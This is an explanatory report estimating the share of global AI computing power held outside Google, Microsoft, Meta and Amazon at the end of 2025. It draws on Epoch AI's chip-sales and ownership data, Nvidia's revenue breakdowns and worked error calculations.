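# AI computing power held outside Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

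## What is counted, and who falls outside the four largest owners

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon own most of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that roughly a third of the world's AI computing power lay outside those four companies at the end of 2025. Many sources also count Oracle among the big companies, which lowers the outside share to 29%. The five companies' combined share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% by the end of 2025.

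The world total came to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The third held outside the four largest owners was therefore the equivalent of between six and seven million chips, around four times what OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was using at the time for all its research and products. The two figures partly overlap, because that third includes chips that OpenAI rents from Oracle and from CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company.

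### Chips and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which training or running a model requires. Nvidia sells the most, first its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and now Blackwell. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also sell AI chips. A leading chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws around 1,000 watts at full load (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). A data center houses thousands of these chips and supplies their electricity, cooling and network connections. The whole site draws roughly twice the power of the chips alone.

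People in the field call computing power "compute". The word sometimes means the number of calculations that went into one model, but in estimates of ownership it means hardware.

Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. (8-bit is a low-precision number format now common in AI.) Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds.

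The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, with a total computing power of about 20 million H100e. The two figures happen to match because chips weaker than an H100 roughly offset stronger ones. Nvidia's share differs between the two measures, at about half of the chips but over 66% of the computing power.

The H100e is a measure of theoretical computing speed. It leaves out how much memory a chip has, how fast data moves in and out of it, how well chips exchange data with each other and how reliable the software is. So an H100e from an AMD chip may be more or less useful than an H100e from a TPU, depending on the job. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It is less accurate for inference (running a finished model to answer requests), where the bottleneck is often memory.

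Capacity for "agentic" inference, the kind of work AI agents do over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while ordinary 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 analysis listed in *AI chips*, Epoch AI's running index of its research. If so, two owners with equal H100e could differ a good deal in how many agents they can run, and the one with newer chips could probably run more. H100e also doesn't measure time in use, so a chip that is idle half the day counts as much as one that runs constantly.

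### Chips held and chips sold

The stock of compute is everything held at a given date. The flow is what chipmakers sell in a given period, such as a quarter. People discussing who has the chips often quote percentages of both side by side, though the two can differ a lot.

An owner's share of the total stock of AI computing power can change quickly because most of the stock is recent. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the computing power at the end of that year had been sold during it. A company that bought little before 2025 and a great deal that year would already look like a major owner. An early buyer that stopped buying at the end of 2024 would have seen its share fall by about two thirds in a year, even if it kept all its chips.

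The stock is also larger than the amount of compute in operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the dataset behind the ownership estimates, is a running total of deliveries that does not subtract retired chips. Epoch thinks retirements matter little so far because most chips are recent. The delay between sale and operation matters more. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the finished servers must then be shipped to a data center and installed. If this takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were. Nobody knows whether the delay is longer for small owners than for large ones, but if it is, the share of operating compute outside the four was somewhat under a third.

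### Owning, hosting, renting and using

Four parties can have a claim on the same chip: the company that owns it, the host that owns the building and power supply, the cloud company that rents it out, and the customer that uses it. Oracle, for example, leases its data centers and spends most of its investment budget on the computing equipment inside them. At its campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

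A data center's user can change quickly while its owner stays the same, as happened at Colossus 1, a large data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's AI company xAI built it to train its Grok models. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, and in 2026 Anthropic, a direct competitor that develops the Claude models, agreed to rent the entire site. Epoch AI now lists SpaceX's AI division as the owner and Anthropic as the user.

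The gap between owning and using is widest among the AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025: OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both owned very little of it. Google is the opposite case. It owned around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was probably using only about 1.6 million. The rest went to Google's cloud customers and to other work inside the company, such as choosing which advertisements to show. (The ranges are wide. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.)

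Companies outside the four largest owners hold a third of the world's compute, but the share available to them can be larger or smaller than that. Anthropic runs mainly on chips that belong to Amazon and Google, so a company can use a great deal of compute while owning almost none. On the other hand, Meta rents from CoreWeave and Oracle, and Microsoft rents from smaller clouds and passes some of the capacity on to its own customers. Part of the compute that the four do not own is therefore used by them or their customers.

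A chip's location doesn't establish who owns or uses it. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, but an American company may well put its chips abroad, and a Chinese one may rent chips in another country.

### Why ownership itself is blurry

It can be unclear who owns a chip. xAI and outside investors jointly own Colossus 2, and Meta has a similar arrangement for its planned Hyperion data center. In these joint ventures, the technology company typically controls the machines while investors hold part of the asset. Other companies own their chips outright but pledge them as security for loans, so the lender has a claim on the hardware if the company fails to pay. Epoch AI assigns all of these chips to the technology company, without applying strict legal criteria, and warns readers not to treat the results as a statement of anyone's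 assets. That seems the right choice for a study of who controls compute, though it means that other people may have largely paid for hardware listed as "owned by xAI".

Ownership is even less clear in newer deals. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, has joined with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion, for Anthropic, closed in June 2026, according to *Broadcom Q3 Results* in the trade publication CRN. A Broadcom filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* states that Anthropic "will access through Broadcom" about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, which leaves open who will own the chips.

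The estimates for the end of 2025 assign all TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, to Google, because it had kept them all. But Google has begun selling TPU systems to outside customers, and Anthropic wants at least a million chips, according to the industry research firm SemiAnalysis. From 2026 onward, some TPUs may therefore belong to other companies, and their computing power will have to be counted under those companies instead of Google.

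### The holders outside the four

Oracle is the largest owner in the remaining pool, meaning all AI compute that the four largest owners do not own. It became known for database software and now runs a large cloud business, and it mainly rents out its AI chips. OpenAI is its biggest cloud customer, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is also a customer.

The next group after Oracle is the neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is by far the largest. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are also well known, and there are at least dozens more. Their customers range from small firms that need a few chips for a week to Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia compute that it cannot assign to a named owner, though it has no full breakdown.

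Few AI developers own their hardware. xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the hardware it used, and as part of SpaceX it now also rents capacity to Google and Anthropic. Tesla, another of Musk's companies, is unusual because it uses its chips mainly to develop driving software for its own cars. These estimates do not count the different chips inside the cars that run the finished software. In September 2025, Tesla reported training capacity equivalent to 120,000 H100s.

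Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). They use Huawei chips as well as Nvidia and AMD chips, which are mostly versions designed to comply with US export rules. "China" in these figures means companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese state. The figures exclude smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent from foreign clouds.

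Governments and public research laboratories own some machines. The US national laboratories, for instance, run large clusters for scientific simulation and AI. Most of these public machines are small by commercial standards. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 23,536 Nvidia chips in the main part of Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, compared with 200,000 in Colossus 1.

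Companies own much more of what governments call their AI capacity than governments do. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support to strengthen their countries' position in AI, and it attributed around 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to them. The term is more a marketing label than an accounting category. In most cases, a government supports the project and a company owns the chips. Often that company is a national cloud, a domestic provider that the government backs or favours so that computing stays under national control.

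Finally, ordinary businesses buy chips for themselves, usually because they want more control over their systems or want to keep private data on their premises. They are the hardest group to track, because a company with a few hundred chips in its own server room has little reason to announce it.

These groups overlap, so adding up their shares would count some chips twice. A French neocloud with state backing could be a neocloud, a national cloud and a sovereign AI project. SpaceX is an AI developer that now also rents out computing power. When ByteDance rents from Oracle, the chips count as Oracle's even though a Chinese company uses them. Smuggling also complicates the count, because chips recorded as sold outside China may end up inside it. Most smuggled chips seem to travel through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies.

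The "Other" category in Epoch AI's charts is what remains after subtracting every owner named in the charts, including Oracle, xAI and the Chinese firms. It is therefore only part of the computing power held outside Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and reading it as the total makes that total look much smaller than it is.

### Four companies or five

Whether to group Oracle with the four largest owners is partly a matter of judgment. Epoch AI lists the "hyperscalers", companies that run data centers on the largest scale, as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta "and sometimes Oracle". Oracle's spending is a fair reason to include it, since it invested about half as much as Meta in the year to November 2025. But for questions about competition and access, the case for leaving it out is stronger, because Oracle rents its chips to AI developers, much as CoreWeave does, and is one of the main alternatives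 for customers trying to avoid Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The choice moves about 1 million H100e between the four and everyone else, which is around 5% of the world total but roughly a seventh of everything outside the four. Some sources also use a different four. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" in Nvidia's sales reports to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, leaving out Meta because it had no cloud business.

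The four largest owners hold roughly two thirds of the world's compute, but in the spring of 2026 Epoch AI reported that share for five companies, including Oracle. Its data at one stage counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which made the world total about 5% too large. Epoch AI (2026) corrected the error on 15 April. The five companies' share of the smaller total is about 71%, which is the current figure, so the double count probably explains the older one. Without Oracle's 5%, the four largest owners hold about 66%.

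## How the remainder is calculated from chip sales

Few companies outside the four largest owners publish how many AI chips they have, so their holdings can't be added up directly. Epoch AI instead estimates how many chips have been bought worldwide and subtracts the number it estimates went to Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It published estimates made this way in October 2024 and April 2026. Both are simple enough to redo roughly by hand, which is worth doing because an error in either of the larger figures carries over into the smaller remainder.

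### The October 2024 estimate

Nvidia doesn't disclose how many chips each customer buys, but it reports its data center revenue every quarter. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) adds up this revenue for the ten quarters from February 2022 to July 2024, for a total of $111 billion. Some of that revenue came from networking equipment, which connects the chips. Epoch AI estimated that 80–85%, or around $90 billion, came from the chips themselves.

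To convert revenue into chip counts, You and Owen assumed that everything Nvidia sold in 2022 was an A100, the H100's predecessor, at $10,000 to $15,000, and that everything sold later was an H100 at $20,000 to $40,000. Revenue from 2023 onward was $96.4 billion. If about 83% of that was spent on chips, at a middling price of $28,000 each, customers bought about 2.85 million H100s. The $15 billion from 2022 corresponds to roughly 940,000 A100s. An A100 has a bit under a third of an H100's speed, so these add about 300,000 H100e. The total is about 3.1 million H100e, which You and Owen gave as roughly 3 million.

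The price per chip is the main weakness of this calculation. The revenue from 2023 onward corresponds to 4 million H100s at $20,000 each, but only 2 million at $40,000.

You and Owen then estimated each large customer's share of Nvidia's revenue as a range: 12–25% for Microsoft, 7.5–15% for Meta, 6–12% for Google and 5–12% for Amazon. The last three ranges overlap heavily. Each range contains the estimate that analysts at Bloomberg, the financial data company, had made for the same customer in August 2024: 19% for Microsoft, 10% for Meta, 7% for Google and 6% for Amazon.

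The chip counts are also close to Epoch's central estimates if the ranges are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes products such as gaming chips. Total revenue was 1.29 times data center revenue, so Microsoft's middle value of about 17% becomes 22% of data center revenue, or 670,000 of the 3 million chips. The same calculation gives about 410,000 for Meta and 300,000 for Amazon. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, lists Epoch's central estimates as 660,000 for Microsoft, 400,000 for Meta and 290,000 for Amazon.

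Google's range works out at about 330,000 Nvidia chips. Voronoi describes 320,000 of Google's 1.24 million H100e as Google's own TPUs, but these are probably the Nvidia chips, with TPUs making up the other 920,000 H100e. If Voronoi's label were right, Google would have owned 920,000 H100e of Nvidia hardware, far more than Microsoft, which was Nvidia's largest customer according to The Decoder, a news site that covered the estimate.

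Epoch used two sources for its estimate of Google's TPUs. TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, estimated production from the revenue of Broadcom and memory makers. SemiAnalysis reported that Google was running "millions" of TPUs in data centers drawing more than a gigawatt. Epoch converted that gigawatt into about 650,000 H100 equivalents by assuming that the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPUv4, an older model.

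The four companies held about 1.67 million of Nvidia's 3 million H100e, which leaves 1.33 million for everyone else. Adding Google's TPUs brings the total to 3.9 million, so the four held 66% and everyone else 34%. If all four companies' shares were at the low end of their ranges, everyone else would have had 1.8 million H100e, and if all four were at the high end, only 0.5 million. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the remainder is still quite uncertain.

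### Why the two estimates don't show a stable share

The four largest owners also held about 66% at the end of 2025, but something probably changed in between. The TPUs are the main reason to think so.

The Nvidia part of the old estimate is close to what newer data show. The January 2026 version of Epoch AI's sales data lists chip models by quarter, and the Nvidia rows up to June 2024 add up to 2.6 million H100e. Adding a third of the next quarter, to reach the end of July, gives about 2.9 million. But the TPU rows add up to only 470,000 H100e by June 2024, about half the older figure of 920,000. Using the newer TPU figure raises the share held outside the four companies in mid-2024 from 34% to 38%.

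Part of the gap arises because You and Owen compared chips by their speed in 16-bit arithmetic, while the 2026 estimate uses 8-bit. This makes no difference for most chips because they, like the H100, run twice as fast in 8-bit. But the TPUv4 runs no faster in 8-bit, so its rating drops from about 0.28 H100e to 0.14, and an estimate that treats the whole fleet as TPUv4s would fall by half. The newer data also leave out TPUs made before late 2022.

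The old estimate also left out every chip designer except Nvidia and Google. For AMD that was a small omission, since its AI chip revenue was about 4% of Nvidia's. For Amazon it mattered more. You and Owen saw no public evidence that Amazon had deployed its own chips on a large scale, but the January 2026 data attribute about 260,000 H100e of them to the first half of 2024, nearly as much as all the Nvidia chips in the older Amazon estimate. (Epoch has since cut its Trainium2 figures, so the real amount was probably lower.)

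The 2026 series is a better guide to the trend because it applies one method throughout. In that series, the share outside the five hyperscalers fell from 37% to 29% in under two years.

### Splitting up Nvidia's sales

The 2026 estimate starts from total sales for each chip designer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data explains that the Nvidia and AMD figures are again based on revenue, but now by chip model and quarter. Epoch then assigns the chips to owners, with all TPUs going to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to China. For AMD it relies on Omdia, a technology research firm, which estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about half the units of AMD's main AI chip, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch isn't confident in those shares and lets Meta's vary between 30% and 60%.

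Nvidia's chips are hard to assign to owners, and they largely determine the result because they provide two thirds of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data starts with Nvidia's statements to investors. For most quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" made up 45–50% of its data center revenue. Epoch interprets that group as excluding Meta. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia instead reported that "hyperscalers" made up slightly over 50%. It described these as its top five customers, which therefore include Meta. Adding Meta barely changed the percentage, so the big companies' share must have fallen that quarter. Nvidia also said that its other customers had led the growth.

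Epoch assumes that Nvidia attributes chips sold through server makers such as Foxconn or Dell to the final customer, so a chip sold to Foxconn and destined for Microsoft counts as a Microsoft chip. If Nvidia counted only direct purchases, the big companies would own more than these percentages suggest, and everyone else less. Epoch's reading is more plausible, because so much hardware passes through server makers that the big companies' direct purchases alone could hardly account for half of revenue.

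Nvidia's statements limit only the group's total, so Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide it among the companies. Bloomberg estimated that, through January 2025, Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google 5.6%. Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch rescales Omdia's counts to revenue shares, averages the two sources, and divides by 0.88 because data centers brought in 88% of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch acknowledges in *AI Chip Owners* that it only has access to the research that such firms share publicly.

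| Company | Share of Nvidia's total revenue, 2024 | Share of data center revenue, 2024 | Share Epoch uses for most of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.5% | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7% | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 7% | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | – | roughly 5% | 7–8% |

The last column needed more judgment because Epoch had no comparable analyst estimates for most of 2025. Epoch instead used capex, the money companies spend on buildings and equipment. Microsoft and Meta get most of their AI chips from Nvidia, so their Nvidia purchases should make up a steady or growing share of their capex. If Meta had stayed at 11% of Nvidia's sales, that share would have shrunk in 2025, while Meta was building heavily for AI. Epoch therefore raised Meta to about 13%. Meta's statement in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year gives this some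 support. That would have been about one in eight of all Hopper chips sold, though Meta never confirmed that it bought them.

Capex is a weaker guide to Google's and Amazon's purchases from Nvidia, because both also spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon builds warehouses too. Epoch therefore relies partly on press reports that each had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell systems by January 2025. That is about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue for the year. Some customers cancelled or delayed orders because of overheating, but a share much below 5% is still unlikely for either company.

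The rounded shares don't match Nvidia's statements exactly. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle total about 47% in the table, but Nvidia put them at roughly 50% for the first half of the year. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Epoch scales down the shares of all five companies so that they total 53%.

Every input is uncertain, so Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates everyone's holdings, and repeats this many times. The published figure is the median result, and the published range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns against reading the ranges separately. Even if two companies' ranges overlap, the company that looks smaller may have little chance of being the larger one, because part of each range comes from uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, which would raise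 or lower both companies' holdings together.

### The correction for discounts

Big customers pay less per chip, so their share of Nvidia's chips is larger than their share of its revenue. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less for Hopper and Blackwell servers than neoclouds do, and Epoch uses a formula to correct for this.

Let *p* be the full price of a chip, *d* the hyperscalers' discount and *h* their share of the market. A hyperscaler pays *p*(1 − *d*) and everyone else pays *p*, so the average price is:

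*hp*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)*p* = *p*(1 − *hd*)

Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by this average price gives too few chips, because the hyperscaler actually paid less than the average. The correction is the average price divided by the price it paid:

*p*(1 − *hd*) / *p*(1 − *d*) = (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

With *h* = 0.5, the ratio is 0.975/0.95, or 1.026, for a 5% discount and 0.95/0.90, or 1.056, for a 10% discount. Epoch therefore raises its hyperscaler chip counts by about 3–6%.

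Buyers outside the five hyperscalers pay more than the average price, so the correction multiplies their chip counts by 1 − *hd*, a cut of 2.5% with the smaller discount and 5% with the larger. These buyers hold a little over 5 million H100e of Nvidia hardware, so the correction lowers their total by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 million H100e.

*h* should be the hyperscalers' share of chips, while the 50% is a share of revenue. The difference hardly matters, because with a 10% discount hyperscalers get 52.6% of the chips for half of the revenue, and the factor becomes 1.053 instead of 1.056. It matters more that neoclouds' prices may not be typical of everyone outside the hyperscalers. Nvidia invests in some neoclouds and supports them in other ways because it doesn't want to depend on a few powerful buyers, so they may get better terms than a hospital or a car maker ordering a handful of servers.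 In that case the correction is slightly too small.

### What is left outside the four

This calculation gives the 71% share that Epoch AI reports for the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025. Roughly adding up the parts gives a similar figure. The five own around 60% of Nvidia's compute, or 8 million H100e. Google's TPUs add almost 4 million, Amazon's own chips about 1.1 million and AMD chips perhaps 0.8 million. The total is nearly 14 million out of 20 million, or 69%, and rounding probably explains the difference.

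The other 29% is about 5.8 million H100e. Adding back Oracle's 1.1 million brings the remainder to 6.9 million H100e, or about 34% of the world total.

| Owner | Million H100e, end of 2025 | Share of the pool | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.1 | 16% | about 1 million from Nvidia, the rest AMD |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 | 16% | about 0.7 million from Huawei, 0.4 million from Nvidia |
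| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 12% | company filings |
| xAI | 0.55 | 8% | data center records |
| Tesla | 0.12 | 2% | company statement, September 2025 |
| Everyone else | 3.2 | 46% | subtraction |
| **Total** | **6.9** | **100%** | |

The CoreWeave figure includes chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed. Without them, the figure would be 0.78 million. The larger number belongs in this table because the world total also counts chips from the time of sale.

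Nearly half the pool, 3.2 million H100e in the table, has no named owner. Epoch says roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to none of the owners it tracks individually, which allows a partial check: a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 13 million H100e is about 3.3 million. But the check uses the same sales data and hyperscaler shares as the table, so it mainly confirms the arithmetic. A direct count isn't possible yet, because Epoch's records of individual large data centers covered only a minority of the world's compute in early 2026. Some of the unnamed chips have probably been smuggled into China, and Epoch has estimated those separately since 30 April 2026.

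### Small errors become large ones

The four largest owners hold about 13.1 million H100e. If that figure is 5% too high, 0.65 million H100e belong to other owners, and the remainder grows from 6.9 million to almost 7.6 million, or by nearly 10%. If the figures for Oracle and the other named owners stay the same, all of the extra compute goes to the "everyone else" row, which rises from 3.2 million to almost 3.9 million, or by 20%.

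A percentage error in the amount subtracted is multiplied by the ratio of that amount to the amount left. For the pool, the ratio is 13.1/6.9, so a 1% error in the four companies' holdings becomes a 1.9% error in the pool. For the unnamed owners, the ratio is 13.1/3.2, so the same 1% error becomes about 4%.

Epoch AI ran into this problem when it counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, an error recorded in its *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data. The world total was only 5% too large, but the whole error went into "Other", which at the time still included CoreWeave and Tesla. "Other" should have been about 4.2 million and was nearly a quarter too big. The five hyperscalers' 14.2 million was 68% of the inflated total, which fits the "about two-thirds" that Epoch AI gave that spring. The launch announcement is dated 6 April, before the correction, but its text now has the corrected figure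 of over 70%.

An error matters much less when it changes the holdings of one of the four companies and the world total by the same amount. In March 2026 Epoch cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data. That removed around 0.7 million H100e from both Amazon's total and the world total, so the amount outside the four stayed the same and its share rose by only about one percentage point. Uncertainty about TPUs works the same way. Epoch AI estimates them at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, and the share outside the four is about 36% at the low end of that range and a little over 33% at the high end.

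An error in the figure for Nvidia's total sales would also leave the pool's share almost unchanged, but it would change the unnamed owners' total considerably. If Nvidia had sold 10% less compute, the world total would fall by 1.3 million H100e. The five hyperscalers would lose about 0.8 million of that, because Epoch calculates their holdings as percentages of Nvidia's sales. The figures for CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla come from elsewhere and wouldn't change, so the unnamed row would lose the remaining 0.5 million, about a sixth of its total.

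Errors in how Epoch divides Nvidia's sales between the hyperscalers and everyone else matter most. Nvidia shipped about 9 million H100e in 2025, so each percentage point of that year's sales is about 90,000 H100e. Epoch also estimated Microsoft's and Meta's purchases directly from their capex, and got 18% and 11% of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue instead of 21% and 13%. Using those lower figures would move about 0.45 million H100e from the four hyperscalers to the remaining pool, which would then be 37% of the world total. The unnamed part would be 14% larger.

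Nvidia's statements limit this kind of error. If Epoch has attributed too much to Amazon and too little to Microsoft, the two mistakes cancel out in the total, because the group must still account for about half of Nvidia's revenue. The total outside the group is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one company inside it. But "approximately 50%" could mean 48% or 52%, and in the quarters when Nvidia reported only on cloud providers, its statement did not constrain the estimate for Meta.

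None of these alternatives changes the share held outside the four companies by more than about three percentage points, so "about a third" is a reasonable description. The figure for unnamed owners is much less certain, and the true number could plausibly be 2.5 million or 4 million H100e.

### Missing chips, late chips and old chips

The ownership data cover chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They leave out chips designed by Meta and Microsoft. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but Epoch AI considers both companies' programs far smaller than Google's and Amazon's. Counting these chips would raise the four companies' share a little. The ownership data also leave out chips from the Chinese designer Cambricon, which Epoch now tracks in its sales data. Counting those would presumably raise China's holdings and therefore the remainder.

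Epoch estimates most owners' chips from sales, but xAI's mainly from data center capacity already in operation. Any chips that xAI had bought but not yet switched on are therefore probably in the "everyone else" row instead of xAI's, though they still count towards the remainder. Chips that Nvidia has made but not delivered aren't counted at all. Nvidia's whole inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a quarter's sales.

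The cut-off date matters more when the stock grows this fast. Early in 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of just over 15 million H100e, compared with 20 million now. Its data ended in late October 2025 for Nvidia and early November for TPUs, so most of the difference is probably chips sold in the last weeks of the year.

Epoch's sales data also give a rough upper limit on the effect of retired chips. The Nvidia chips sold in 2022 amount to about 0.27 million H100e. If their owners had scrapped all of them, the world total would be just over 1% smaller. Even if they had all belonged to companies outside the four, the remainder would be only 4% smaller.

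The estimate's age is a bigger problem. Epoch AI updated its sales data on 24 November 2026, but as of 3 December, its *Data Insights* series of short analyses had no ownership split for any date after December 2025. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, half as much as all the TPU compute Google had held nine months earlier.

Some of those TPUs may not belong to Google. Anthropic had placed $21 billion of orders for them by early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt for Anthropic during the year. Epoch converts that into about 600,000 chips, or roughly 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic owned almost no chips at the end of 2025. If it owns these outright, it will have added more computing power to the remainder in 2026 than Oracle held in total at the start of the year.

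## Nvidia's own split of its sales

No ownership estimate covers 2026 yet, but Nvidia has split its quarterly sales by type of customer since May 2026. In the quarter ending in October 2026, 44% of its data center revenue came from customers outside the group it calls Hyperscale, well above the third of the world's compute held outside the four largest owners. The figures can both be right because the first is a share of one company's revenue in one quarter and the second is a share of all the compute held.

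### Hyperscale and ACIE

Nvidia used to tell investors roughly what percentage of data center revenue came from its biggest customers. In May 2026 it began publishing dollar amounts for two categories, Hyperscale and "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise" (ACIE), with figures going back to early 2024. According to the notes to that month's revenue table, Hyperscale covers "the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies". ACIE covers all other data center customers. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, quotes the company's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as including government-backed projects, regional neoclouds, ordinary businesses and data centers cut off from the internet in ACIE.

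Neither definition lists companies or sets a size threshold. An "AI cloud" belongs in one category and a "public cloud" in the other, but CoreWeave rents out chips much as Oracle does, so Nvidia has to decide case by case where each company belongs.

ACIE also differs from the remaining pool. Oracle isn't one of the four largest owners, but it presumably counts as Hyperscale because it runs a public cloud. Large Chinese internet companies may count as Hyperscale too.

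The table gives Nvidia's current figures in billions of dollars. The last two columns show the effect of a revision in August 2026, when Nvidia moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale | ACIE | ACIE share | Moved to Hyperscale | ACIE share before the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 52% | 0.2 | 53% |
| July 2024 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 49% | 2.8 | 60% |
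| October 2024 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 49% | 2.2 | 56% |
| January 2025 | 19.9 | 15.6 | 44% | 0.9 | 46% |
| April 2025 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 43% | 4.7 | 55% |
| July 2025 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 41% | 0.3 | 42% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 31% | 4.8 | 41% |
| January 2026 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 32% | 8.4 | 46% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 43% | 5.2 | 50% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 45% | not published | – |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% | not published | – |

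The October 2026 split comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. The two amounts are very likely right, because they add up to the $107.6 billion of data center revenue that Nvidia announced, and the 195% annual growth given for ACIE matches the revised figure for October 2025.

ACIE sales stayed between $15 billion and $17 billion from October 2024 to October 2025, while Hyperscale sales more than doubled. ACIE sales then almost tripled in the following year. These figures fit Epoch AI's finding that the big companies' share of the world's compute rose through 2024 and 2025, and suggest that the rise slowed or stopped in 2026. The shift towards smaller customers hasn't been steady, though. In the latest quarter Hyperscale grew by 23% and ACIE by 18%, so ACIE's share fell by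 a percentage point.

### One company changes category

In a note to its August 2026 table, Nvidia said it had moved a company, which it didn't name, to Hyperscale "due to a change in their business model". It recalculated the earlier quarters as if that company had always been there.

One customer made a large difference to the split. The revised figures lower ACIE's share of data center revenue for the quarter ending in April 2026 from 49.7% to 42.8%. They also raise Hyperscale revenue for the quarter ending in January 2026 by about 25%, from the $33.8 billion Nvidia had reported in May to $42.2 billion.

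Growth rates changed even more. In May, as Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants to Decouple Its Reputation From Meta, Amazon, Google, and Microsoft* reported, Hyperscale revenue had grown 12% from the previous quarter and ACIE revenue 31%. The revised figures made ACIE look smaller but raised its growth in that quarter to 60%, while Hyperscale's fell to 2%.

The change also made Nvidia's results harder to compare with forecasts, because analysts had made theirs before Nvidia moved the company. Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*, found that Hyperscale revenue for the July quarter was 11.7% above analysts' average forecast and ACIE revenue was 4.1% below it. If the company bought about $5 billion of hardware that quarter, as it had the quarter before, then under the old categories Hyperscale revenue would have matched the forecast and ACIE revenue would have been about 8% above it.

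### Is the company SpaceX?

Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management thinks the company is SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SPCX Now Accounts for 5% of Nvidia Revenue* (2026), Munster estimated that SpaceX made up about 5% of Nvidia's total revenue in the July quarter, up from roughly 3% the quarter before. He said the change made sense because SpaceX would soon be adding data centers on the same scale as Meta and Amazon, though Nvidia's stated reason was the company's business model rather than its size.

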